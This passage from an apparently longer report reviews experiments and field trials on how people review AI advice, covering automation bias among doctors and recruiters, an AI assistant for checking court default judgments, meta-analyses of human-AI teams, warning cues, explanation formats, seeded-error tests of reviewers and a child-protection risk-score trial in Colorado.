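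The trial does not show that the course was useless. As Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group, and untrained doctors might have done worse. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so it compares wrong advice only with right advice.

Wrong advice from people can cause the same problem. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A hospital that replaced its AI tool with a senior colleague's notes would still have to worry about errors in the notes.

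### When the evidence contradicts the AI

In many jobs, reviewers eventually see how their decisions turned out, which could teach them that a system is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether this happens. In their first experiment, 105 doctors treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered. The AI's labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

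The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50 for both groups. Their ratings averaged 70 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group.

The doctors' own choices helped make the labels look right. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "high" group would recover but only about 48% of the "low" group, because fewer "low" patients received the drug. To discover the mistake, a doctor had to compare treated with untreated patients under each label. But a typical doctor left only about three of the 30 "high" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison.

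In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Doctors in the "high" group still gave it to 78% of their patients and rated its effectiveness at 68, while those in the "low" group gave it to 37% and rated it at 47. The correct rating was zero. At those treatment rates, a typical doctor would have seen about 16 treated patients recover in the "high" group and 8 in the "low" group. A doctor who doesn't ask how many patients would have recovered anyway can easily credit the drug with those recoveries.

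Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been a reasonable response to an unfamiliar disease, because the doctors had no medical history or other evidence to check them against. Doctors also normally work with validated classifications. This explains the first few treatment choices better than the final ratings, which the doctors gave after seeing 60 outcomes. Ordinary internet users had made the same mistake in an earlier version of the experiment, so medical training did not seem to protect against it.

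A benefits agency can create the same illusion by investigating mainly the claims its risk model flags. Most of the incorrect claims it finds will then be flagged ones, even if the model's scores are no better than chance.

### Biased advice in hiring and lending

Discrimination is harder to test than a wrong diagnosis, because a single decision rarely reveals it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the European Commission study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). Each professional made 12 decisions, choosing one of two applicants each time. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had performed well.

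One group worked without AI. A second group had an AI system that ignored gender and nationality. A third group had one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow automated advice, rather than automation bias.

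This weak influence still changed who got chosen. The professionals favoured women when they had no AI, but with the discriminatory system they favoured men and their choices also shifted against Italians. The fair system removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias, because the professionals' own preferences still affected their choices. A regulator who looked only at how rarely they followed the AI might conclude that they were deciding independently.

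The payment may explain why the warning had so little effect. The discriminatory system predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91% against 85% in the researchers' tests), so participants who wanted to earn more had a reason not to reject it. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual oversight is not enough and recommends clear guidelines on when to override an AI system.

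In an American experiment, people followed biased advice much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 online participants, who did not have to be recruiters, to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two were White men with suitable résumés, two were equally qualified Black, Hispanic or Asian men, and the fifth was unqualified. Participants had four minutes per job. They made one set of choices without AI and three with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

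Without AI, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When the AI's recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices matched them almost exactly. For high-status jobs, a system that favoured White candidates 74% of the time led participants to favour them 75% of the time. When the AI recommended only White candidates for these jobs, participants favoured them 90% of the time, and they favoured non-White candidates about as often when it recommended only those. In some conditions, even people who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them.

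The lead author, Kyra Wilson, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." The 90% figure suggests that many accepted obvious bias too. But participants had to choose three of four equally good candidates, so every choice had to favour one group, and no single choice was wrong, even if the AI broke the tie. Each participant also saw only three sets of recommendations. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how bias passes from a system to an employer than of how often recruiters miss mistakes they could have found.

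### Court files: an experiment in which review worked

When someone who is sued does not respond, a court can issue a default judgment, which is a ruling for the other side without a trial. Staff lawyers at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County spend about four minutes checking each request for a default judgment from companies that buy unpaid debts. An audit of 188 such judgments found that the court should have refused 4% outright.

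Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant based on the language model GPT-4.1 that checks whether a request meets seven legal requirements. One requirement is that the last payment on the debt was recent enough for the company to sue. For each requirement, the assistant recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", quotes the evidence, and links to the page it came from. Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without. The errors in the recommendations were the assistant's own mistakes rather than errors planted by the researchers.

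| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment is proven and recent enough | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Evidence supports the balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Evidence supports the debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt is proven | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
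| Debtor's agreement to the debt is shown | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| File contains a valid sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |

On average, the assistant raised the students' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time they needed by about a quarter. The gains in accuracy were statistically significant for the first three requirements in the table. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

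Worledge and colleagues also found that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. In a few cases per requirement, a student accepted a wrong recommendation on a question that an unaided student had answered correctly. These losses were smaller than the gains from correct recommendations.

One of the assistant's larger benefits was helping students catch companies that asked for more than they were entitled to. Of the 18 reviews with this fault, students alone spotted it in 61% and students with the assistant in 94%. Students with the assistant also rejected slightly more valid requests, so average accuracy on whether the request matched the complaint rose by only about one point. For someone about to lose part of their wages to a debt collector, catching an excessive request matters more than the slight increase in rejected valid ones.

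### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in how often the AI was wrong and in what participants could do to check it.

| Experiment | Wrong advice | How participants could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds (Schlicker and colleagues) | 10% to 100%, depending on the block | Listen to the recording again |
| Mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | 12 of 40 suggestions | Look at the image again |
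| Written cases (Qazi and colleagues) | Planted errors in 3 of 6 cases | Reason through the case and consult other sources |
| Invented disease (Vinas and colleagues) | Labels unrelated to the drug's effect | Compare treated and untreated patients |
| Court files (Worledge and colleagues) | 2% to 13%, depending on the requirement | Open the quoted page |

*Ease of checking* is the most plausible explanation for the good result in court. A student who doubts the date of the last payment can click on the quotation and read it, which is faster than searching the 55 pages of an average case. But a doctor unsure about the classification of a heart sound can only listen again, using the same skill that left her unsure. Sánchez proposes a similar explanation for why AI has helped doctors more with finding abnormalities in images than with open-ended diagnosis, but calls it a hypothesis. None of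 the experiments described here varied only the ease of checking.

People also need evidence in a form they can use. The doctors in the invented-disease experiments saw every outcome, but to learn that the labels were meaningless, they would have had to keep four running totals in their heads. Quotations help with only some errors. For example, links from Dana's summary to her file would not have led the caseworker to the missing sentence about the cup.

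Reviewers' high accuracy does not by itself show that they checked the advice carefully, because when the advice is rarely wrong, over-relying on it can cause only a few mistakes. A student who accepted every recommendation in the court experiment would have been right 87% to 98% of the time. In the mammogram experiment, almost a third of the suggestions in the main part were wrong, so each radiologist had many more chances to be misled.

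*Skill* explains some of the rest. Without help, the law students were right at least 78% of the time on each requirement, which gave them a sound basis for disagreeing with the advice, while almost half of the participants in the heart-sound experiment had no professional experience. But skill does not always lead to better use of advice. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that experienced clinicians tended to trust AI less than their juniors did, but that clinicians often could not reliably tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Explanations of the AI's output had mixed effects. One of the review's most robust findings was that clinicians' performance dropped substantially when the AI was wrong.

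### What laboratory experiments leave out

None of these experiments had real stakes. The law students received a $100 gift card and a free dinner, and nobody lost a home because of their mistakes. Reviewers responsible for real decisions might be more careful, or more afraid to override a system.

*Workload* is usually lighter in the laboratory. The law students had up to ten minutes for each case, while the court's staff take about four. Under that time pressure, an assistant that points to the right page might help more than it did in the experiment, or reviewers might stop opening the links.

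*Rare errors* are hard to study because an experiment needs enough of them to count. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases, someone who reviews 40 cases has a 67% chance of seeing no errors, and researchers would need about 5,000 reviews to observe 50 errors. They therefore make errors far more common than in practice, which probably makes participants more alert. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, cites visual search research showing that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the *low-prevalence effect*). It also cites evidence that planted errors can overstate detection. A catch rate measured with frequent, planted errors may therefore be too high for a system that seldom fails, even though the total harm is larger in the experiment than in practice.

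These experiments also can't show the effects of *long exposure*, because each person typically takes part for a few hours at most. Over months, reviewers might learn where a system tends to fail, or they might stop checking because it has usually been right. Their skill at working without the system might also fade. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the Los Angeles court, where staff would use the assistant on requests they already have to review.

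## Experiments on improving human review

A change to the review process clearly helps if it raises the catch rate without raising the false override rate. Many changes only make reviewers more or less willing to follow the AI, which tends to move both rates in the same direction.

### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put studies with different scoring systems on one scale, it used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores).

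The combination of human and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, with a g of −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a loss of 2.3 points. The combination did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. AI advice therefore usually improved people's decisions, but relying on whichever was better alone would have improved them more.

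The loss was mainly in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). In tasks such as writing text or making images, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.19), but this estimate comes from only 34 results and is compatible with no effect.

The effect of combining people and AI also depended on which was better at the task. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from one study. In classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling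 when to trust the AI. As AI systems improve, fewer reviewers will be better at the task than the AI they review.

The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, before current models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find studies and extract the data. They found the same pattern. Across 1,955 results, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). The update covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it probably includes few tests of the newest models.

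### Feedback on past decisions

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no *outcome feedback*, so participants never learned the right answers. Only ten of the 74 gave such feedback.

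Results with feedback were somewhat better than results without it, by 0.34 on the same scale (95% interval −0.01 to 0.69). The difference was larger where the AI also explained its advice:

| | Results | g against the better of human and AI alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

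The difference may arise because feedback teaches people which explanations to believe. But none of the studies compared the same task with and without feedback, so the cause may be something else about the few studies that provided it. Berger and colleagues therefore call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Even if feedback works, many workplaces can't provide it quickly. Dana's caseworker would learn that the refusal was wrong only months later, and only if Dana appealed and won. Feedback can also mislead, as it did in the invented-disease experiments.

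### Warning cues

Another remedy is to tell reviewers which outputs to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who also ran the trial of flawed ChatGPT advice, tested this in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 doctors six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. They had planted clinically significant errors in the advice for three of the cases.

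Half of the doctors saw the advice alone. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a traffic light for each case. According to the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered for the trial, three language models each rate their confidence in the advice, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

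Qazi and colleagues report that doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Planted errors had lowered scores by 11.6 points in the earlier trial. The score covers all six cases, so any harm the cues did when the advice was correct was smaller than their benefit when it was flawed. But the overall score doesn't show how much the catch rate and the false override rate each changed. The trial also tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped.

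The traffic light works only if the checking models detect the error. One of the three was GPT-5.1, which had also supplied the advice. It may well detect an error that a researcher inserted, but it is less likely to detect its own mistakes. The other two were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

An invented example shows how cues could do harm when the checkers share the adviser's errors. Suppose a doctor catches 40% of wrong advice without cues. With cues, she catches 60% of the wrong advice that gets a red light but only 20% of the rest, because she is reassured when she sees no red light. If the checkers give a red light to 80% of wrong advice, she catches 52% overall. If they share many of the adviser's errors and give a red light to only 40%, she catches 36%, less than she would without cues. With these numbers, cues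 raise her catch rate only if the checkers flag more than half of the wrong advice.

Averaging can also hide a useful disagreement between models. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90% and the three models' ratings are 100%, 100% and 75%, the average is about 92% and the light is orange, even though one rating is well below ChatGPT's usual accuracy. A deployer should therefore test such cues on the adviser's past mistakes before relying on them.

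### Explanations and their format

Explanations could help reviewers check an output, or they could just make it more persuasive. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations had no significant effect on average. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI that explained its advice, but the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats for AI advice. In the study, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4 advice that gave mainly an answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The ranges in the table depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

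| Format | Accuracy of the AI alone | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first diagnosis | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91% to 94% | 30% |

The step-by-step format seems to have lowered the false override rate. Radiologists rejected correct advice less often than they did with the plain answer, and rejected wrong advice about as often. However, a radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

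The list of five diagnoses did worst. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that it looks complete even when it isn't, so doctors stop looking for other diagnoses.

Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from GPT-4 giving more right answers when asked to reason in steps. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4's answer was equally correct in every format, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. But this comparison leaves out the cases where the format may have mattered most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists.

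Explanations can have a different effect on people who know less. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with AI advice that was right for ten and wrong for two. When the advice gave only a prediction and a confidence level, right advice raised accuracy by 8.6 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.6. When a language model also explained the prediction in words, right advice raised accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong advice lowered it by 21.1.

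The explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. The average gain in this experiment was still larger with explanations (7.7 points) than with the prediction alone (4.8 points), because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects on right and wrong advice stayed the same, explanations would do worse than the prediction alone once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

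Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that wrong advice did not lower the doctors' accuracy, and that they did best when shown only the AI's prediction. But without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers for wrong advice to change. Experience still seemed to help, since medical students who did the same task deferred to wrong advice more than the doctors did, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

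The kind of explanation may account for some of the difference between the two studies. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study read the reasoning of the model that had made the diagnosis. In the skin study, one model made the prediction and a second wrote a justification for it, even when the prediction was wrong. For instance, the second model could describe an unusual but harmless mole in terms that doctors use for melanoma.

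### Who judges first

Xu and colleagues also varied the order of judgement. Half of the participants made a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and half saw the AI's first. To make the effort similar, the AI-first group also reconsidered each case with the AI's answer hidden. When the AI was wrong, both doctors and untrained participants did worse if they had seen its answer first. The researchers put this more cautiously in their 2026 *Nature Medicine* abstract, writing that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

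This result supports cognitive forcing, but cognitive forcing did not help in the heart-sound experiment. The two results could both occur if committing to an answer first makes people less willing to change it, so that they reject more wrong advice but also more correct advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnoses when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped when doctors saw them afterwards.

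Suppose a reviewer who answers before seeing the AI's answer, a form of cognitive forcing, catches 50% of the AI's errors instead of 40%, but wrongly overrides 5% of its correct answers instead of 3%. The final error rate rises from 8.7% to 9.5% if the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, but falls from 20.1% to 18.5% if it is wrong in 30%. With these numbers, cognitive forcing reduces errors only if the AI is wrong in more than one case in six.

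### Training

The EU's AI Act will require deployers to choose trained reviewers, but these experiments show little about which training works. Doctors in the cue trial needed at least ten hours of training in using language models, and the cues still improved their scores, so they had been missing some errors despite the training. Neither this trial nor the earlier ChatGPT trial had an untrained group, so they can't show how many errors the training prevented.

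The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues suggests a different kind of training course. Dana's agency could have caseworkers practise on closed claims that doctors have re-examined, and show them the right answer after each one, whatever they had decided. The doctors in the invented-disease experiments did not get this feedback on every case. An agency could test the course cheaply by giving it to half of its new staff and comparing the two groups' catch rates and false override rates.

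### Dividing cases between people and AI

A deployer can let the AI decide the cases where its confidence is high and give people the rest, instead of improving review of every output. Evidence for this approach comes from an experiment on chest X-rays by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues, which Moehring described in an interview, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025). More than 225 radiologists took part. The AI alone was more accurate than about three quarters of them, but AI assistance did not make them more accurate on average.

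The average combined two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's assessment made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident, especially that a patient did not have the condition, and less accurate when it was uncertain.

Moehring attributes this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall, and they treated its assessment as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a condition, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the radiologist's estimate to 70%. The AI also estimates 70%. Together, the two estimates would justify about 84% if the AI had independent evidence, but still only 70% if it was responding to the same shadow.

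In a second experiment, fact-checkers did worse than the AI alone on the statements it was confident about, sometimes overriding it when it gave a 95% chance that a statement was true. Together, the two experiments suggest letting the AI decide when it is confident, and having people decide the uncertain cases without seeing its assessment.

The following invented figures show how this could work for 1,000 X-rays, 700 of which the AI is sure about.

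| | Errors in 700 confident cases | Errors in 300 uncertain cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 14 | 90 | 104 |
| Radiologist alone | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| AI decides confident cases, radiologist decides the rest | 14 | 45 | 59 |

Dividing the cases between the AI and people works better than leaving them all to either one, because each is better on its own share. This requires a confidence score that tracks the AI's accuracy, which some of the set-ups in Yorke's experiment lacked. It also requires people to be better than the AI on the uncertain cases, which may be hard for everyone. Nobody reviews the 14 errors the AI made with high confidence, so the deployer still has to re-examine a random sample of confident cases.

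A trial of simulated consultations gives some reason to assign cases by difficulty. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 consultations with an AI-simulated patient, some with a diagnostic assistant and some without. The assistant raised the share of consultations in which the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three from 62% to 75%. It added 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases, but in the easiest quarter doctors did 8 points better without it. However, the researchers classed cases as hard if the unassisted doctors had done badly on them, so the doctors' bad luck on some cases exaggerates the contrast.

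People and AI can also divide the work within a case. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned them separate parts of a task in advance, and the average effect in those three was positive but inconclusive (g = 0.22). In the 2026 update, combinations with some division of labour did better than those without. Dana's agency could have the software find every passage in her file about her hands and the caseworker judge what they mean. This would also avoid a legal problem, because letting the software refuse high-confidence cases on its own would be the kind of solely automated decision that Article 22 of the GDPR restricts.

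### Measuring review with planted errors

A deployer that tries any of these remedies can use a seeded error test to measure whether its own reviewers have improved. The deployer takes closed cases with reliably known correct answers, attaches wrong AI outputs to some and correct outputs to others, and mixes them all into the reviewers' normal work. The cases with correct outputs are included to measure the false override rate. Afterwards the deployer removes all the test cases so that no real person receives a decision based on them.

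Small tests give imprecise estimates of how often reviewers catch AI errors. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers wrongly override 5% of its correct decisions. The final error rate would be 10.9% with a catch rate of 36%, which is worse than the AI alone, and 6.4% with a catch rate of 81%. The deployer therefore can't tell from this test whether review helps. If reviewers catch 120 of 200 planted errors, the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%, and the final error rate is below 10% across that range.

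Few reviewers could work through 200 planted errors, so a deployer would usually combine many reviewers' results. The combined figure measures the team as a whole and may hide a reviewer who approves everything. It is also less precise than its confidence interval suggests if the reviewers' results differ a lot.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. In Cusacovich and colleagues' trial, the assistant also produced suggestions in the consultations where doctors couldn't see them. When the hidden suggestion was wrong, doctors made the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). When they could see the wrong suggestion, they matched it in 29 of 51 (57%), a difference that could be due to chance. AI systems and doctors evidently tend to go wrong on the same confusing cases, so someone who plants an error in a randomly chosen case will often pick one that the reviewer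 finds easy. The matches with hidden suggestions also show that a reviewer can repeat the AI's mistake without having been misled by it.

Planting errors makes errors more common than usual, as in laboratory experiments. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases, 400 files contain about four real errors. Adding 20 files with planted errors raises the error rate to almost 6%.

Other planted errors are harder to catch than real ones. A researcher who wants a demanding test may write only subtle errors, while real systems also make obvious ones, such as reporting that a physical examination took place during a telephone call. Reviewers may also have less information than in live cases, because they can't phone the claimant in a closed case to ask about a doubtful detail.

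The best test material is probably the system's own past mistakes, which the deployer can collect by thoroughly re-examining a random sample of closed cases. If it collects only mistakes that reviewers or claimants noticed at the time, the test will leave out the ones that are hardest to notice.

### Short experiments and repeated exposure

Even a well-designed test describes reviewers at one moment. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use a system. They propose measuring four effects. Suppose that, after six months, four groups of doctors have these accuracy rates:

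- **80%** for doctors who have never had the AI.
- **86%** for doctors using it for the first time.
- **82%** for doctors who have used it throughout.
- **77%** for doctors who have used it throughout but have just lost access.

The *immediate effect* is the gain on first use, here 6 points. The *habituation effect* is the difference between long-term and first-time users, here −4 points, perhaps because the long-term users have stopped checking. The two add up to the *global effect* of 2 points, the gain a hospital gets if it keeps using the system. The *skilling effect* is the difference between doctors who have just lost the AI and those who never had it. Here it is −3 points, which would mean that using the AI has reduced the first group's skill.

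A single-session experiment mainly measures the immediate effect, which in this example is three times the benefit the hospital eventually gets. It can also make a useful system look harmful if reviewers need a few weeks to learn where the system fails.

To separate the effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people always have the AI, some never do, some receive it at different times and some lose it at different times. Many trials, including one by Cusacovich and colleagues, instead give each person the AI for a random selection of cases. In such a trial, someone who becomes less careful through using the AI may also be less careful in the cases without it. She may also become less careful more slowly than she would in a hospital that used the AI for every patient, because she has it only some of the time.

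## Field trials and natural experiments in working institutions

Some institutions have tested AI tools on real cases, with their own staff making the decisions. The tools produced good results in breast screening, probably brought gains in child protection, and had almost no effect in a bail court.

### What randomising access can show

Suppose an agency lets its staff use a tool in a random half of their cases. The two halves are equally difficult on average, and the same staff handle both under the same rules. If the people whose cases were in the half with the tool later fare better, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, access to the tool is the reason. An audit of the tool can't show this because it leaves out the staff. Laboratory experiments include people who use the tool, but their answers don't affect anyone's health or liberty.

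Randomisation also gets around part of the selective labels problem, which here means that outcomes are missing for people whom a court did not release without bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that researchers can still measure how a tool changes a judge's error rate. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases without a tool and 1,000 with it, with cases assigned to each group at random.

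| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, then rearrested | 180 | 160 |
| Released without bail, not rearrested | 570 | 580 |
| Bail demanded | 250 | 260 |

With the tool, 20 fewer people commit a new offence after the judge releases them without bail. Nobody knows how many people in either group had to pay bail unnecessarily. But both groups contain about the same number of people who would have stayed out of trouble without bail, and with the tool the judge releases 10 more of them, so she must be demanding unnecessary bail from 10 fewer. Altogether she makes 30 fewer mistakes, although the number she makes with or without the tool is unknown.

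These trials measure the effect of giving staff access to a tool. If staff often ignore the tool, this effect is smaller than the effect of using it. Most of the trials also have no group in which the tool decides alone, sometimes because the law forbids it, so they directly show only whether people do better with the tool than without it.

When nobody has run a trial, researchers look for a *natural experiment*, an event that works like random assignment but that they did not arrange. For example, many courts assign cases to judges at random.

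### Child protection in Colorado

When someone in one large Colorado county reports that a child may be in danger, a team of about five social workers usually has to decide within minutes whether to send an investigator. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial there with 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. The teams investigated about 30% of reports. They could look up a risk score for each child in a randomly chosen half of the families.

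The score ran from 1 to 20 and estimated the child's chance of entering foster care within two years. A score of 20 meant a 48% chance, and a score of 1 meant less than 0.5%. Foster care was a proxy, since the workers wanted to know whether the child was in danger. The model relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection services and did not use the new report. The workers knew this, and they could look up nearly all of the same history themselves. Consulting the score was voluntary, and a high score did not oblige them to investigate. They recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

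Grimon and Mills then followed the children through statewide hospital records, which the model's developers had not used. With the tool available, injury admissions fell by 21%, from 0.17 to 0.13 per child.

| Finding with the tool available | Size | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer injury admissions | 21% | Planned outcome, p = 0.068 |
| Lower harm index, combining six kinds of hospital visit | 0.05 standard deviations | p = 0.046, but only the six parts were planned, not the index |
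| Fewer children in the worst 1% on the harm index | 60% | p = 0.004, but not planned |
| Investigators found injuries more often | 11% of investigated children instead of 6% | Significant at the 5% level |
| Fewer investigations of Black children | 13 percentage points | Imprecise, with only 170 Black children |
| Workers with the tool did better than the tool alone | Small | Modelled, and not statistically distinguishable |

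If the tool had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference in injury admissions at least this large about 7% of the time. All six kinds of hospital visit became less common, but no single reduction was significant at the 5% level. The total number of hospital visits did not change significantly, so families had probably not just become less willing to seek care. As a further check, Grimon and Mills looked at cases where a temporary fault hid the score when the tool should have been available. Those children fared about as well as the control group.

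However, the tool did not measurably reduce repeat reports to the agency or removals to foster care, although the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals. The analysis also leaves out about a third of the randomised children, for reasons that include having siblings already in the trial and a coding error that overwrote some assignments. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities between groups, but this result came from a software problem. The corrected estimates still suggest that the disparities shrank by half or more, but they are also compatible with no change.

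The tool appeared to narrow a large racial gap in investigations among lower-scoring children, but the result is uncertain. Without the tool, teams were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-median score than another child with a similar score. With the tool, the two rates were about the same. Grimon and Mills found no clear increase in harm among the Black children whom teams no longer investigated, but some of the groups in this comparison contained as few as 23 children, so the trial could easily have missed one.

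### How a score can help people who do not follow it

When the workers could see the scores, they did not investigate high-scoring children more often, and the total number of investigations stayed the same. But they chose different children within each range of scores. The children they decided not to investigate went on to have less hospital-recorded harm than the equivalent children in the control group, which suggests that the workers had become better at recognising who was safe.

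This makes sense because a high score means a child is at risk but not that another visit would help. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a long, disorganised family history, leaving the team more time to consider what was new. The discussion notes give some support for this. With the tool, teams were 4.3 percentage points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new" or "prior" (p = 0.039), and 4.1 points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059). Almost all of the reduction in harm came from complicated reports, such as those with uncertainty in the notes.

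The catch rate and the false override rate apply when a system proposes an answer and a reviewer accepts or changes it. They do not describe this kind of help well, because the Colorado tool gave the team one piece of information and the team decided on the answer.

The trial could not test whether the tool would have done even better by deciding alone, because state law requires investigations of certain allegations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills instead modelled a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores. They had to try different values for how much an investigation helps a child. They also assumed, in the rule's favour, that children investigated by the workers but not under the rule would have been just as well off without an investigation. Even so, workers with the tool did slightly better than the rule for realistic values, though the difference could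 be due to chance.

Comparing who would be investigated requires fewer assumptions, because it only involves ranking the children by score. Following the rule would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers investigated, whether or not the workers had the tool.

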